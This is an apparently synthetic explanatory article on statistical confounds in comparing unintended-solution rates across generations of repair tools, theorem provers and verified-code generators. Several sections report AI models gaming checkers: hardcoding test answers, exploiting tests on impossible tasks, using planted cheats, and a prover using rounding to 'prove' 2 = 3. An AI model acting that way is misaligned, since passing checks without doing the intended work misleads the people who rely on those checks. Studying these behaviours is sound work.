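# Confounds in comparing unintended-solution rates across generations of search tools

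## Search tools, their checkers and solutions nobody intended

A search tool is a computer program that proposes one candidate solution after another until an automatic test, called its checker, accepts one. Program repairers search for bug fixes, theorem provers search for proofs, and generators of verified code search for programs that come with a proof of correctness. Because the checker only approximates what people want, a tool sometimes finds an unintended solution, which passes the check but does not do what the task's designers meant.

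Researchers have counted unintended solutions since the mid-2010s, and the counts differ between older and newer tools. They may differ because the newer tools are stronger, but test suites, task sets, search budgets and standards of correctness have also changed, and each can affect the count on its own. Separating these causes takes some knowledge of how the tools and their checkers work.

### Repairing programs against tests

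A repair tool starts with a buggy program and a suite of tests. At least one test fails because of the bug, while the others pass and record behaviour that the repair must keep. The tool edits the program, runs the tests on each edited version, or candidate, and stops when one passes them all or when its budget of candidates or hours runs out. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) calls this generate-and-validate repair. A candidate that passes all the tests is an accepted solution, known in program repair as a plausible patch.

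Take an invented example, a function that should report whether a year is a leap year:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    return year % 4 == 0
```

Three tests pass: 2023 is not a leap year, 2024 and 2000 are. A fourth test expects 1900 not to be one, because century years count only if 400 divides them, and this test fails. A repair tool might propose:

```python
def is_leap(year):
    if year == 1900:
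        return False
    return year % 4 == 0
```

All four tests now pass and the checker accepts the patch, but the function is still wrong about 1800 and 2100. A patch with the real century rule would pass the same four tests, so the test results don't distinguish the two patches.

Program repair researchers call a patch that passes the tests used in the search but is still incorrect an overfitting patch. In *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale*, Ye, Martinez and Monperrus (2019) attribute the problem to incomplete tests. Researchers can catch such patches by hiding some tests from the tool. Smith and colleagues did this with buggy student versions of six small C programs, each with two independent test suites. The tool used one suite to produce patches, and the researchers graded them on the other.

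*GenProg* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2012) introduces its repair tool with a web server example that shows a larger gap. An attacker could crash the server by sending a request with a negative length. One edited version survives the attack because it no longer processes any requests. Adding a test that fetches a page and compares it with the expected copy rules that version out. Each test closes some gaps, but no finite suite closes them all.

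### Proving theorems in a proof assistant

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematics in a formal language that a computer can check. The user states a theorem in that language, and the prover applies tactics, which are commands that reduce a goal to simpler subgoals, until no goals remain. For example, if the goal is to show that n ≤ m implies n + k ≤ m + k, an induction tactic leaves two subgoals, the case k = 0 and the step from k to k + 1. Tactics can contain errors, so the proof assistant Lean passes their output to a kernel, a small core program that checks every step.

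A sound proof kernel is a far stricter checker than a test suite because it covers all cases at once. However, *h1* (2026), which presents a recent prover of that name, points out that kernel checking establishes a formal proposition but does not establish that the proposition expresses the intended problem. A formal statement that fails to express the intended problem is a misformalization.

Lample, Lachaux and colleagues (2022), in *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, print a clear case. Problem 6 of the 2001 International Mathematical Olympiad concerns whole numbers a > b > c > d > 0 with

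ac + bd = (b + d + a − c)(b + d − a + c),

and asks for a proof that ab + cd is not prime. The formal version declared the four numbers as natural numbers. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so that 3 − 5 equals 0. The last factor therefore no longer means b + d − a + c. It means max(b + d − a, 0) + c.

The numbers 21, 18, 14 and 1 satisfy the equation in ordinary arithmetic, where both sides equal 312. In Lean the last factor becomes 0 + 14 instead of 12, so the right-hand side becomes 364 and the equation fails. No other numbers satisfy the hypothesis either, because the right-hand side in Lean's version always exceeds the left by at least (b − c)(c − d), which is positive. A theorem with an impossible hypothesis is true whatever its conclusion, so the same hypothesis could also be used to prove that ab + cd *is* prime. The prover's proof was valid and the kernel correctly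 accepted it, but Lample and colleagues note that the proof fails on the corrected statement.

### Generating verified code

Verified code generation combines the two settings. The tool writes a program, and a verifier proves that the program meets a specification, typically a set of conditions on its inputs and outputs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports success rates for language models of 82.2% in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, 44.2% in Verus, a verifier for Rust, and 26.8% in Lean. The benchmark separates one group of tasks because their specifications are weaker and allow more trivial solutions.

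*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how trivial an unintended solution can be. A Dafny method should compute how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long, but its specification requires only that the result not be negative. A method body that always returns 0 therefore verifies, even though the original program returns 462 for one input. Silva and colleagues generated this substitute to expose the weak specification, but a search tool working from the specification alone could submit the same solution.

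The problem also shows up in the ordinary output of such tools. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline that ships a program only if its proof refers to a separately written specification. On two sets of Rust tasks, 11.48% and 14.82% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues do not attribute every failure to the specification, because a failed hidden test shows that something is wrong but not where.

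### Rates, strength and generations

The unintended-solution rate can be a share of accepted solutions, tasks or attempts, so it needs a stated denominator. If a tool returns ten patches for a hundred bugs and four of them overfit, its rate is 40% of accepted solutions and 4% of tasks.

The definition does not depend on motive. A genetic search that finds a harmful deletion by chance and a language model that deliberately copies expected answers into its code both produce unintended solutions if the checker passes them. Some recent work uses a broader definition. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) includes, under the term "reward hacking", cases where a model hardcoded some answers and still failed the visible tests.

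A tool's strength is how well it finds solutions that the checker accepts, whether through a better method, a better model or more search. Unintended solutions count towards strength, since the checker accepts them too. For example, the 77% average success rate that Le Goues and colleagues report for GenProg is the share of runs that found a patch passing the tests.

A generation is a release or family of tools that researchers compare with earlier or later ones. In program repair, the sequence begins with the method in *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009), which became GenProg. It deletes, inserts and swaps statements at random, keeps the variants that pass more tests, and recombines them. Every statement it inserts comes from elsewhere in the same program. *Automatic Patch Generation by Learning Correct Code* (Long and Rinard, 2016)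 described a later tool, Prophet, which uses a statistical model trained on successful human patches to rank candidates by likely correctness before running the tests.

Language models then began writing the patches themselves. In *A Survey of LLM-based Software Repair*, Yang, Cai and colleagues (2025) sort 66 such systems into four groups: models with extra training for repair, models that work from a prompt, fixed workflows set by a designer, and agents, in which the model decides at run time what to do next. Provers changed in a similar way. The 2022 system of Lample and colleagues used a language model to suggest tactics and a tree search to choose among them, and it learned from its own earlier searches. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) evaluates three of its trained successors, DeepSeek-Prover, Goedel-Prover and Kimina-Prover.

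In medicine, a dose-response relation holds when more of a drug produces steadily more, or less, of an effect. The corresponding claim about search tools is that the unintended-solution rate rises or falls steadily as tools get stronger from one generation to the next, and that the added strength causes the change.

A confound is something other than strength that differs between the compared tools and also affects the measured rate. Suppose researchers grade an old repair tool's patches by running a few hidden tests and a new one's by reading them carefully. The new tool may look worse only because readers catch more unintended solutions. Such differences are common. Yang and colleagues found that one benchmark name can cover different variants, numbers of attempts per task and strengths of correctness check.

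### Two rival expectations

Suppose a tool's accepted solutions on a set of tasks consist of U unintended ones and I intended ones. The unintended share is U/(U + I). A stronger tool can find more of both, and the share rises only if U grows by a larger factor than I. The two expectations differ on which number grows by the larger factor.

On one view, stronger search finds more of the gaps in a specification. Most specifications have gaps. In program repair, Long and Rinard (2016) found in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* that incorrect patches that pass the tests typically outnumber correct ones by orders of magnitude. A weak tool misses most of what the checker would accept, so a stronger tool can find more of it, including solutions the task's designers never considered. Lample and colleagues saw this happen in their own proving environment,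 which at first verified numerical expressions approximately. Their model learned to apply the exponential function twice to both sides of 2 = 3, negate both sides, and apply the exponential once more. Both values were then so small that the computer rounded them to zero, and the environment accepted the "proof". The model could prove any statement this way until Lample and colleagues restricted the check to exact arithmetic.

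The best-known experiment on this side comes from outside the three settings. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents by trial and error in four simulated environments, under nine reward functions that differed from the true goal. They varied the agents' power, mainly through model size. In one traffic simulation, the reward was average speed, but the true goal was a short commute. Smaller models let a car merge onto the highway, while larger ones stopped it on the ramp, which kept the highway traffic fast and left the car's passengers stuck. The true reward fell as power increased in five of the nine cases, abruptly in four of them. In one of the other four cases, a variant of the Atari game Riverraid, larger models typically did better on the true reward as well.

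No one had told those agents in words what the task was for, so they had only the reward to go by. This difference leads to the opposite expectation, that stronger tools will understand the task better and need the gaps less. A language model can read the bug report and has probably seen the leap-year rule many times, so writing the rule takes no more effort than special-casing 1900. GenProg could write the rule only if the program already contained suitable statements. Consistent with this expectation, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found smaller differences between visible and hidden test results for stronger models, though the difference was never zero.

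The rate of unintended solutions may also depend on whether a tool can reach an intended one. Gabor and colleagues gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems, nine of which turned out to have tests that reject some valid answers. OpenAI's Codex agent hardcoded test answers on one of the 145 sound problems and on four of the nine faulty ones. Nine problems is a very small sample, but the contrast is consistent with the idea that tools exploit tests when they cannot pass them honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) makes every task impossible to pass honestly. More capable models generally exploited its tests more often, and GPT-5, the best performer, did so on 54% of one set of tasks. That figure measures how often GPT-5 exploits tests when nothing else will pass, not how often it would do so on tasks it can solve.

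Trends over time are no easier to interpret. *ImpossibleBench* also reports that newer Claude models exploited tests less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. Gabor and colleagues found a similar decline among Anthropic's reasoning models but no significant trend across all developers. They warn that a falling rate on a fixed set of problems may mean only that the behaviour has moved to harder problems. A developer may also have trained its newer models specifically not to exploit tests, in which case the decline would have little to do with how strong the models are.

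People who rely on a checker have to plan around whether stronger search tools will produce unintended solutions more often or less often. If the rate rises with strength, a test suite that was good enough for last year's repair tool may be too weak for the next one, and each upgrade calls for better tests and more human review. Mathematicians would have to read formal statements more closely as provers improve. If the rate falls with strength, the same checker becomes safer with every generation, and people could spend less time on review. A trend produced by a confound supports neither policy. A team that cuts back its reviews because published rates have fallen may be relying on improvements to the benchmark's tests that its own test suite lacks.

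## What the rate counts: denominators and the changing set of solved tasks

Two published unintended-solution rates are comparable only if they share a denominator. A tool's unintended solutions (U) can be counted per accepted solution (U/A), per task it worked on (U/T) or per attempt (U/N). An attempt is one complete try at a task, such as a single run of a coding agent.

The choice of denominator can determine which of two tools looks worse. In a hypothetical comparison on 100 tasks, the older tool tries each task once, while the newer one tries up to four times and stops when the checker accepts an attempt.

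| | Older tool | Newer tool |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100 | 250 |
| Accepted solutions | 20 | 60 |
| Unintended solutions | 6 | 12 |
| Rate per accepted solution | 30% | 20% |
| Rate per task | 6% | 12% |
| Rate per attempt | 6% | 4.8% |

The newer tool has a lower rate of unintended solutions per accepted solution and per attempt, but twice the older tool's rate per task. Each rate is useful for a different purpose. A reviewer looking at an accepted patch needs the rate per accepted solution, which is the chance that the patch is wrong. A team that runs the tool on its whole backlog and merges whatever passes needs the rate per task to estimate how many wrong patches to expect. The rate per attempt suits experiments on how often a model cheats, but failed attempts count in the denominator, so a tool can lower this rate just by failing more. The rate per task has a similar weakness, because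 it is zero for a tool that never gets anything accepted.

The rates per task and per accepted solution differ by one factor, the share of tasks on which the tool gets a solution accepted. If each task yields at most one accepted solution,

U/T = (A/T) × (U/A).

Changing the denominator from accepted solutions to tasks therefore always makes the tool with more accepted solutions look worse relative to the other. The same holds for theorem provers, where people can divide the number of unintended proofs by the number of accepted proofs or by the number of statements in the benchmark.

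Even the rate per accepted solution becomes ambiguous when a tool returns several patches for one bug. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) defines a repair tool's precision as correct patches divided by plausible patches. *Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models in Automated Program Repair* (2025) uses the same word for correctly patched bugs divided by plausibly patched bugs. If a tool returns ten plausible patches for a single bug and one of them is correct, its precision is 10% by the first definition and 100% by the second.

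Some percentages that look like unintended-solution rates measure something else. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, audited 33 studies and declined to pool their rates because the denominators did not match. For example, test generators exposed 51 of 189 patches as overfitting in one study and 274 of 381 in another. The 189 were a mix of correct and incorrect patches, while the 381 had all already been labeled "overfitting". The second rate therefore measures how well the test generators detect overfitting, not how common overfitting is. Wu and colleagues recommend that researchers report the denominator at every filtering step.

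### One set of counts, two denominators

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) reports counts that allow the calculation both ways. The study used 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened collection of 500 real issues from Python projects. For each issue, a repair system called Agentless wrote a patch, and a test generator called e-Otter++ wrote a test from the issue description and the old code. If the patch passed the generated test, the researchers ran the project's own hidden tests for that issue. They repeated the experiment with two language models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o.

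They then added a refinement step. When the first patch failed the generated test, the model was given the test and the execution logs and could revise the patch or the test up to 15 times.

| Model | Refinement | Passed generated test | Of these, failed hidden tests | Share of accepted patches | Share of all 449 tasks (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | no | 229 | 50 | 21.8% | 11.1% |
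| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | yes | 251 | 64 | 25.5% | 14.3% |
| GPT-4o | no | 176 | 58 | 33.0% | 12.9% |
| GPT-4o | yes | 198 | 71 | 35.9% | 15.8% |

The last column divides the paper's published counts by 449 and does not appear in the paper itself. Without refinement, the models' rates differ by 11 percentage points per accepted patch but by less than 2 points per task. GPT-4o's accepted patches were wrong more often, but it had fewer of them. The two denominators are easy to mix up. Ahmed and colleagues' written definition divides by "the total instances", while their table divides by accepted patches.

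Neither denominator gives a clean comparison of the two models, because each model generated the tests used to check its own patches. If GPT-4o writes weaker tests, more of its wrong patches pass, which raises its rate for a reason unrelated to how it repairs code.

In Ahmed and colleagues' data, the model with more accepted patches had the lower rate, so dividing by tasks instead of accepted patches narrowed the gap. Dividing by tasks widens the gap when the tool with more accepted patches also has the higher rate. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) reran three tools' accepted patches from the full set of 500 tasks against every test in each project, whereas the benchmark runs only some of the test files. CodeStory had 26 incorrect patches among 311 accepted ones, and OpenHands had 19 among 265. CodeStory's rate is therefore about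 a sixth higher per accepted patch (8.4% against 7.2%) and more than a third higher per task (5.2% against 3.8%).

Over several generations the rate per task can climb without any change in the quality of accepted solutions. The research organisation METR asked maintainers of three open-source projects whether they would merge patches that five models had written for the same 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), accepted patches rise from 30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 63 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The unadjusted gap between the share of tasks passing the tests and the share earning a merge widened by 15.5 percentage points a year. That gap is a rate per task. Suppose the maintainers had merged exactly half of every model's accepted patches. The gap would still have grown from 16 points to 33, simply because there were more patches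 to refuse. METR also reports merges as a share of accepted patches, which avoids this problem, and it treats the widening trend as weak evidence because it depends on which models are in the sample. (Maintainers also refused patches for poor style, so not every refusal marks an unintended solution.)

### How stronger tools change the set of solved tasks

Dividing by accepted solutions removes one bias, but the rate still depends on which tasks were solved. Refinement gave Claude 22 more accepted patches, all on tasks where its first patch had failed the generated test. Of these, 14 (64%) failed the hidden tests, compared with 22% of the patches accepted on the first try. For GPT-4o, 13 of the 22 patches added by refinement failed the hidden tests.

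To check whether the failures came from models tailoring patches to a test they could see, Ahmed and colleagues hid that test and told the model only whether its patch had passed. Fewer patches passed, but the share of those that failed the hidden tests stayed between 57% and 72% across both models. A model can still tailor its patches using a pass-or-fail signal repeated 15 times, and each of these groups has fewer than 20 patches. Even so, the tasks themselves seem to have contributed to the failure rate, since they were the ones left over after an honest first try.

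The same thing can happen between generations. A stronger tool typically keeps most of the tasks that its predecessor solved and adds harder ones. If unintended solutions make up more of what passes on hard tasks, the stronger tool's overall rate rises even when it has improved everywhere. Here is an invented case:

| | Old tool: accepted | Old tool: unintended | New tool: accepted | New tool: unintended |
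|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 80 | 8 (10%) | 100 | 8 (8%) |
| Hard tasks | 20 | 10 (50%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| All | 100 | 18 (18%) | 200 | 48 (24%) |

The new tool has a lower unintended-solution rate than the old one on both easy and hard tasks, but its overall rate is a third higher. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. Both tools have higher rates on hard tasks, which supply half of the new tool's accepted solutions but only a fifth of the old tool's, so hard tasks raise the new tool's average more. Counting unintended solutions per task widens the gap, because the new tool's 48 and the old tool's 18 are divided by the same number of tasks.

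*PracRepair* (2026) presents a repair tool and tests it with two language models on Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs. With GPT-3.5, the tool found accepted patches for 332 bugs and correct ones for 275. With GPT-4o, the stronger model, it found accepted patches for 413 and correct ones for 333. Of the bugs with an accepted patch, 17.2% had no correct patch with GPT-3.5, compared with 19.4% with GPT-4o.

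GPT-4o may really be more likely to produce unintended patches, but the totals also fit other explanations. If it found accepted patches for all 332 of GPT-3.5's bugs, and 57 of them were unintended, as with GPT-3.5, then a rate of 28% on the 81 additional bugs would account for the whole increase. GPT-4o could even have done better on the original bugs, with 50 unintended patches instead of 57, if 30 of its patches for the additional bugs were unintended. Only results for each bug could show which explanation is right.

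### Are unintended solutions commoner on harder tasks?

The argument depends on this, and the evidence is mixed.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, studied a checker that compares only a model's final answer with the right one. Human readers then looked for correct answers that rested on flawed reasoning. For Qwen2.5-Math-72B, the share of accepted answers with flawed reasoning rose with benchmark difficulty across three sets of competition problems. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), five models played versions of Wordle, Tower of Hanoi and the 15-puzzle with planted ways to cheat. For most models and games, the rate of cheating per attempt rose with difficulty. If the cheats work and honest wins become rarer, the share of wins achieved by cheating must rise too.

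Zhao and colleagues found that stronger models show smaller differences between visible and hidden test results, which favours the optimistic view. They also found that the difference grows with the size of the task. The largest difference was 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for programs over 25,000. These are differences between test scores, not shares of unintended solutions, but they follow the same pattern as the invented example, with better results for stronger models and worse results on bigger tasks.

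Other results show the opposite trend or no clear trend. *Countdown-Code* (2026) measured how often programs written by models trained with reinforcement learning cheated, counting only programs that passed the visible tests. Every model had a lower rate on LeetCode problems than on the easier HumanEval benchmark. The paper's explanation is that harder problems are also harder to cheat on.

In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited 1,854 patches that had passed the tests for tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of real software issues used for training. They counted a patch as wrong only if two language models judged it incorrect and running a script exposed the error. By that strict rule, 26.1% were wrong. They also grouped the tasks by difficulty, measured by how many of a small model's eight attempts passed. In every group, between 19% and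 36% of the passing patches were wrong.

However, a pass count is an awkward measure of difficulty here. Loose tests accept more patches, including wrong ones, so they make a task look easier. This could hide a real tendency for hard tasks to produce more wrong patches.

Overly strict tests also distort the measure. In one of Zhang and colleagues' training sets, 74% of the tasks that the small model never solved had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. In one such task, a hidden test required a second feature that the issue never mentioned. Of 40 attempts during training, 30 did what the issue asked and failed. The only attempt that passed had gone beyond the request. When a stronger tool starts to get patches accepted on "hard" tasks, some of those tasks may be of this kind, where doing what the issue says is not enough to pass.

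A changing set of solved tasks can bias the comparison in either direction. It makes the newer tool look worse when hard tasks have more unintended solutions, and better when easy tasks do, as between HumanEval and LeetCode.

### Standardising the task mix

One remedy is to give both tools the same mix of tasks on paper. Sort the tasks into groups, or strata, by difficulty. For each stratum k, work out the tool's rate r_k = U_k/A_k. Then average the stratum rates with fixed weights w_k that add up to 1 and are the same for both tools:

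standardised rate = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K.

An ordinary rate per accepted solution is also a weighted average of the stratum rates, but its weights are the shares of a tool's accepted solutions that fall in each stratum, so they can differ between tools. Using the same weights for every tool removes that difference. Epidemiologists do the same with age when they compare death rates between a young population and an old one.

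In the invented example, standardizing to the old tool's mix of 80% easy and 20% hard tasks leaves the old tool's rate at 18% and gives the new tool a rate of 0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 40% = 14.4%. The raw increase of 6 points is therefore a 9.6-point rise from the harder mix minus a 3.6-point improvement within the strata. With equal weights, the rates are 30% for the old tool and 24% for the new one. The new tool has the lower standardized rate under any weights because its rate is lower in both strata, but the size of the difference depends on the weights.

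When the strata disagree about which tool has the lower rate, the choice of weights can determine which has the lower average. If the new tool's rate on easy tasks were 12% instead of 8%, it would be worse than the old tool on easy tasks and still better on hard ones. The old tool would then have the lower average if the standard had more than five easy tasks for every hard one, and the new tool would if it had fewer. Anyone who chooses the weights after seeing the stratum rates can therefore choose which tool looks better. A sensible standard, chosen in advance, is the task mix of the whole benchmark or of the work people intend to give the tool. With either standard, the stratum rates should be reported next to the average.

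If the new tool's unintended solutions are known only as a total, one can apply the old tool's stratum rates to the new tool's accepted solutions to get an expected number. Epidemiologists call this indirect standardisation. In the original example, the expected number is 100 × 10% + 100 × 50% = 60. The new tool had 48, or 0.8 times as many.

Standardisation can leave some of the bias in place when the strata are coarse. With only two groups, the new tool's hard tasks could easily be harder than the old tool's hard tasks. The grouping also has to be independent of the tools under comparison, and grouping by pass rate has the problem with loose and strict tests described above.

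Standardising also has a problem with small samples. The old tool's 50% on hard tasks is based on only 20 solutions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 30% to 70%. Giving that stratum more weight than it had in the raw data increases the effect of this uncertainty on the overall rate. The standardised rate also describes a hypothetical workload. A team that does use the new tool on hard tasks, and merges what passes, still gets 48 bad patches, up from 18 before.

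### Comparing only the tasks both tools solve

The other common remedy is to compare only the tasks for which both tools have an accepted solution. Each task then serves as its own control, and nobody has to define difficulty.

Suppose the new tool in the example solves all 100 tasks that the old tool solved. If its rate in each stratum stays the same on those tasks, about 14 of its solutions to them are unintended, compared with 18 of the old tool's. This agrees with the standardised result. The new tool's count might be even lower, because the hard tasks that the old tool solved are probably the easier ones in that stratum.

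The comparison has less data than its 100 tasks suggest. Suppose both tools have an unintended solution on 5 tasks, only the old one on 13, only the new one on 9, and neither on the other 73. Only the 22 tasks where the tools differ help show which is better, and chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 13 to 9 about half the time.

The shared set also shrinks as the tools get further apart in ability. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 30 accepted patches in METR's sample, so a comparison restricted to tasks that all five models solved could cover at most 30 of the 95. Those tasks are also not a fair sample of the benchmark. A weak tool gets patches accepted where the bug is simple or the tests are loose, and restricting the comparison to its successes keeps both kinds of task.

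The restriction's most serious drawback is that it removes evidence relevant to the dose-response claim. If stronger search finds gaps in the checker that weaker search misses, it will find some of them on tasks the old tool could not solve, and the restriction excludes those tasks. In the example, the restriction discards half of the new tool's accepted solutions and about 34 of its 48 unintended ones. Standardisation keeps these solutions as long as the old tool has some accepted solutions on tasks of similar difficulty. Where the old tool has none, researchers have no old rate for comparison and can only report the new tool's rate on those tasks separately.

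## Candidate budgets and sampling counts

The tasks a tool solves depend on both how well it searches and how long it is allowed to search. A repair tool's budget can be 12 hours, 300 candidate patches or a single attempt, and a prover's can be one proof or sixteen thousand queries to a language model. If the unintended-solution rate changes with the budget, two copies of the same tool with different budgets can have different rates.

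The candidate budget is a confound for anyone who wants to know whether better models produce more unintended solutions. More search is one form of strength, so a rate that rises with the budget does reflect strength. But the rise can't be credited to a newer model or method, because the owner of the old tool could get the same change by letting it run longer.

### One tool at four budgets

Take a tool that draws candidates for a task independently, checks each one and stops at the first that passes. Each candidate is correct with probability c, unintended but acceptable to the checker with probability u, and otherwise fails. The search reaches candidate n with probability (1 − c − u)^(n−1), so it stops there with an unintended solution with probability u(1 − c − u)^(n−1). Adding this up over a budget of N candidates gives

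P(unintended) = u/(c + u) × [1 − (1 − c − u)^N].

The term in square brackets is the chance that the tool finds anything acceptable within N candidates. Dividing by it gives the chance that an accepted solution is unintended, u/(c + u), which doesn't depend on N. On a single task, a larger budget therefore makes an accepted solution more likely without changing the chance that it is unintended.

Benchmarks contain many tasks, though, and the tasks differ. Suppose half are easy, with c = 0.20 and u = 0.02, and half are hard, with c = 0.001 and u = 0.004. An accepted solution is then unintended 9% of the time on an easy task and 80% of the time on a hard one, whatever the budget. The overall rate still changes:

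| Candidates per task | Tasks with an accepted solution | Hard tasks' share of accepted solutions | Unintended, per accepted solution | Unintended, per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 2% | 11% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 5% | 13% | 6% |
| 100 | 70% | 28% | 29% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 50% | 44% | 44% |

Every row uses the same tool. It solves 99% of the easy tasks within 20 candidates, and after that nearly all new solutions come from hard tasks, where four in five solutions are unintended. The set of solved tasks changes again, this time only because the budget changes.

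As the budget grows from one candidate per task towards an unlimited number, the rate moves from an average weighted by each task's chance of an accepted solution towards one that counts every task equally, which is 44.5% here. The rate rises only if the tasks that take longest to solve also have a higher share of unintended solutions. If harder problems are also harder to cheat on, as *Countdown-Code* suggests, a larger budget lowers the rate.

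The derivation also assumes that the thousandth candidate is as good as the first. Many tools try their most promising candidates first, so later ones are worse and the unintended-solution rate can rise with the budget even on a single task. If a tool started with crude edits, such as deleting statements, the rate could fall as the budget grows.

### Resampling against weak tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how the budget affects language models that write short Python programs, using two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the checker and much larger test suites for the same tasks as hidden tests. On HumanEval they drew at least 200 programs per task from each model. They then shuffled the programs 1,000 times to see what a user with a budget of K attempts would have received by stopping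 at the first accepted program.

As K increased, a larger share of accepted programs failed the hidden tests. Stroebl and colleagues give much the same explanation as in the invented example: most tasks were either easy or hard for a given model, the model solved the easy ones within a few attempts, and wrong programs were more likely to be accepted on the remaining tasks.

They also give a small model of the process, with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B. In this model, 58% of tasks are easy, and a program for an easy task is correct with probability 0.87. The other 42% are hard, and the probability is 0.13. The tests catch three quarters of incorrect programs on either kind of task. These values imply that the chance that a task is hard rises from 42% before the first attempt to 83% after one failure. Among accepted programs, 16% are wrong on the first attempt, 42% on the second, and 58%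 on the third. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the third attempt is not worth making, even if computing is free.

The rise was sharp for Llama 3.1 70B and gradual for the Code Llama and Command families, and Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference. So the gap between two models' rates can depend on the budget, and a comparison at five attempts may not hold at two hundred.

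They also found that weaker models, meaning those less often correct on a single attempt, had a higher share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests. The relation was close to linear across several model families and stronger on tasks with poor tests. For some weaker models, the programs that passed were correct less often than GPT-4o's unfiltered first attempts, so these models cannot match GPT-4o by resampling, however large their budget.

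The two findings matter for the dose-response claim because a better model lowered the rate while more attempts raised it, and both count as strength. If a new generation combines a better model with a larger budget, its rate could rise or fall, and the two effects can't be separated from the overall rate alone.

Wang and colleagues found a less clear pattern in their study of flawed mathematical reasoning. Accuracy generally rose with the number of samples, whether measured by the automatic check or by human judgement. The gap between the two measures persisted, but they do not report that it widened. If the gap stayed constant, a smaller share of accepted answers would be flawed, because the number of accepted answers grows. The result does support the more modest conclusion that extra sampling does not eliminate flawed solutions.

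### Wider search in a fixed time

Long and Rinard ran the classic experiment on repair budgets from before language models. They tested two tools, Prophet and SPR, on 69 defects from eight large open-source programs. Both tools edit the program with the same set of transformations, but Prophet orders its candidates with a trained model, while SPR uses hand-written rules.

Long and Rinard built 16 search spaces for each defect. They let the tools edit the 100, 200, 300 or 2,000 most suspicious statements, with or without a richer set of conditions, and with or without a richer set of replacement expressions. The standard setting was 200 statements and neither extension. For the 24 defects with a correct patch in at least one space, they ran each tool for 12 hours per space and recorded every patch that passed the tests.

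Across seven of the eight programs, Prophet's standard search found 2,564 accepted patches, of which 7 were correct, or one in 366. With the richer conditions, it found 10,968, of which 6 were correct. The proportion of correct patches was higher for the eighth program, the PHP interpreter, at 18 of 285, or one in 16. Its suite of 8,471 tests is more than ten times as large as any of the others.

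Most users would look only at the first accepted patch. Long and Rinard's counts give the following outcomes for the 24 defects, with the rates in the last column calculated from them:

| Tool and space | First accepted patch correct | First accepted patch wrong | Nothing accepted in 12 hours | Unintended, per defect with an accepted patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet, standard | 15 | 7 | 2 | 32% |
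| Prophet, largest | 6 | 11 | 7 | 65% |
| SPR, standard | 11 | 10 | 3 | 48% |
| SPR, largest | 7 | 9 | 8 | 56% |

The largest space contains a correct patch for all 24 defects, while the standard space contains one for only 19, yet both tools found fewer correct patches in the larger space. Long and Rinard give two reasons: the extra candidates use up testing time, and some pass the tests before the tool reaches the correct patch, so it never tries that patch. The choice of denominator also determines whether SPR's unintended-solution rate is higher or lower in the larger space. The rate rises from 48% to 56% per accepted patch but falls from 42% to 38% per defect.

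Long and Rinard changed the space the tools searched, whereas the invented example changed how long they searched. Widening the space adds new wrong patches and spreads the same few correct ones over more than ten times as many candidates, so it lowers c and can raise the ratio of u to c. Searching longer would change neither. It also could not have changed the outcome for the 17 defects where Prophet already had an accepted patch in the largest space, because the first accepted patch would still come first. More time could have changed the outcome for the other seven, but the experiment does not show whether it would have.

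It does show that equal time limits don't make searches equally complete, since in 12 hours a tool can cover a much larger share of a small space than of a large one. The 24 defects are also a favourable sample, because each has a correct patch in at least one of the search spaces. For the other 45, any accepted patch from these spaces would have been wrong.

### Beam sizes and the choice among accepted patches

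Neural repair systems, which translate buggy code into fixed code, usually have a budget set as a number of candidate patches rather than hours of running time. They write each patch piece by piece using beam search. At each step, the system extends its partial patches in many ways and keeps only the most probable ones. The number kept, called the beam size, usually also determines how many finished candidates the system produces.

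Zhong, Li and colleagues, in *Benchmarking and Categorizing the Performance of Neural Program Repair Systems for Java*, removed several differences between such systems. They retrained nine of them on the same bug fixes, gave each the location of the fault, and allowed each 300 candidates for the same 391 bugs. One system, CoCoNut, is an ensemble of ten models, so they took 30 candidates from each model.

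The repair system CodeT5 correctly fixed the most bugs with all 300 candidate patches, but it was not the best with fewer than 100, so a benchmark that stopped at 50 would have favoured a different system. CodeT5's first correct patch for a bug came on average at position 66, compared with 27 for CodeBERT. Two of the systems gained little after about 80 candidates.

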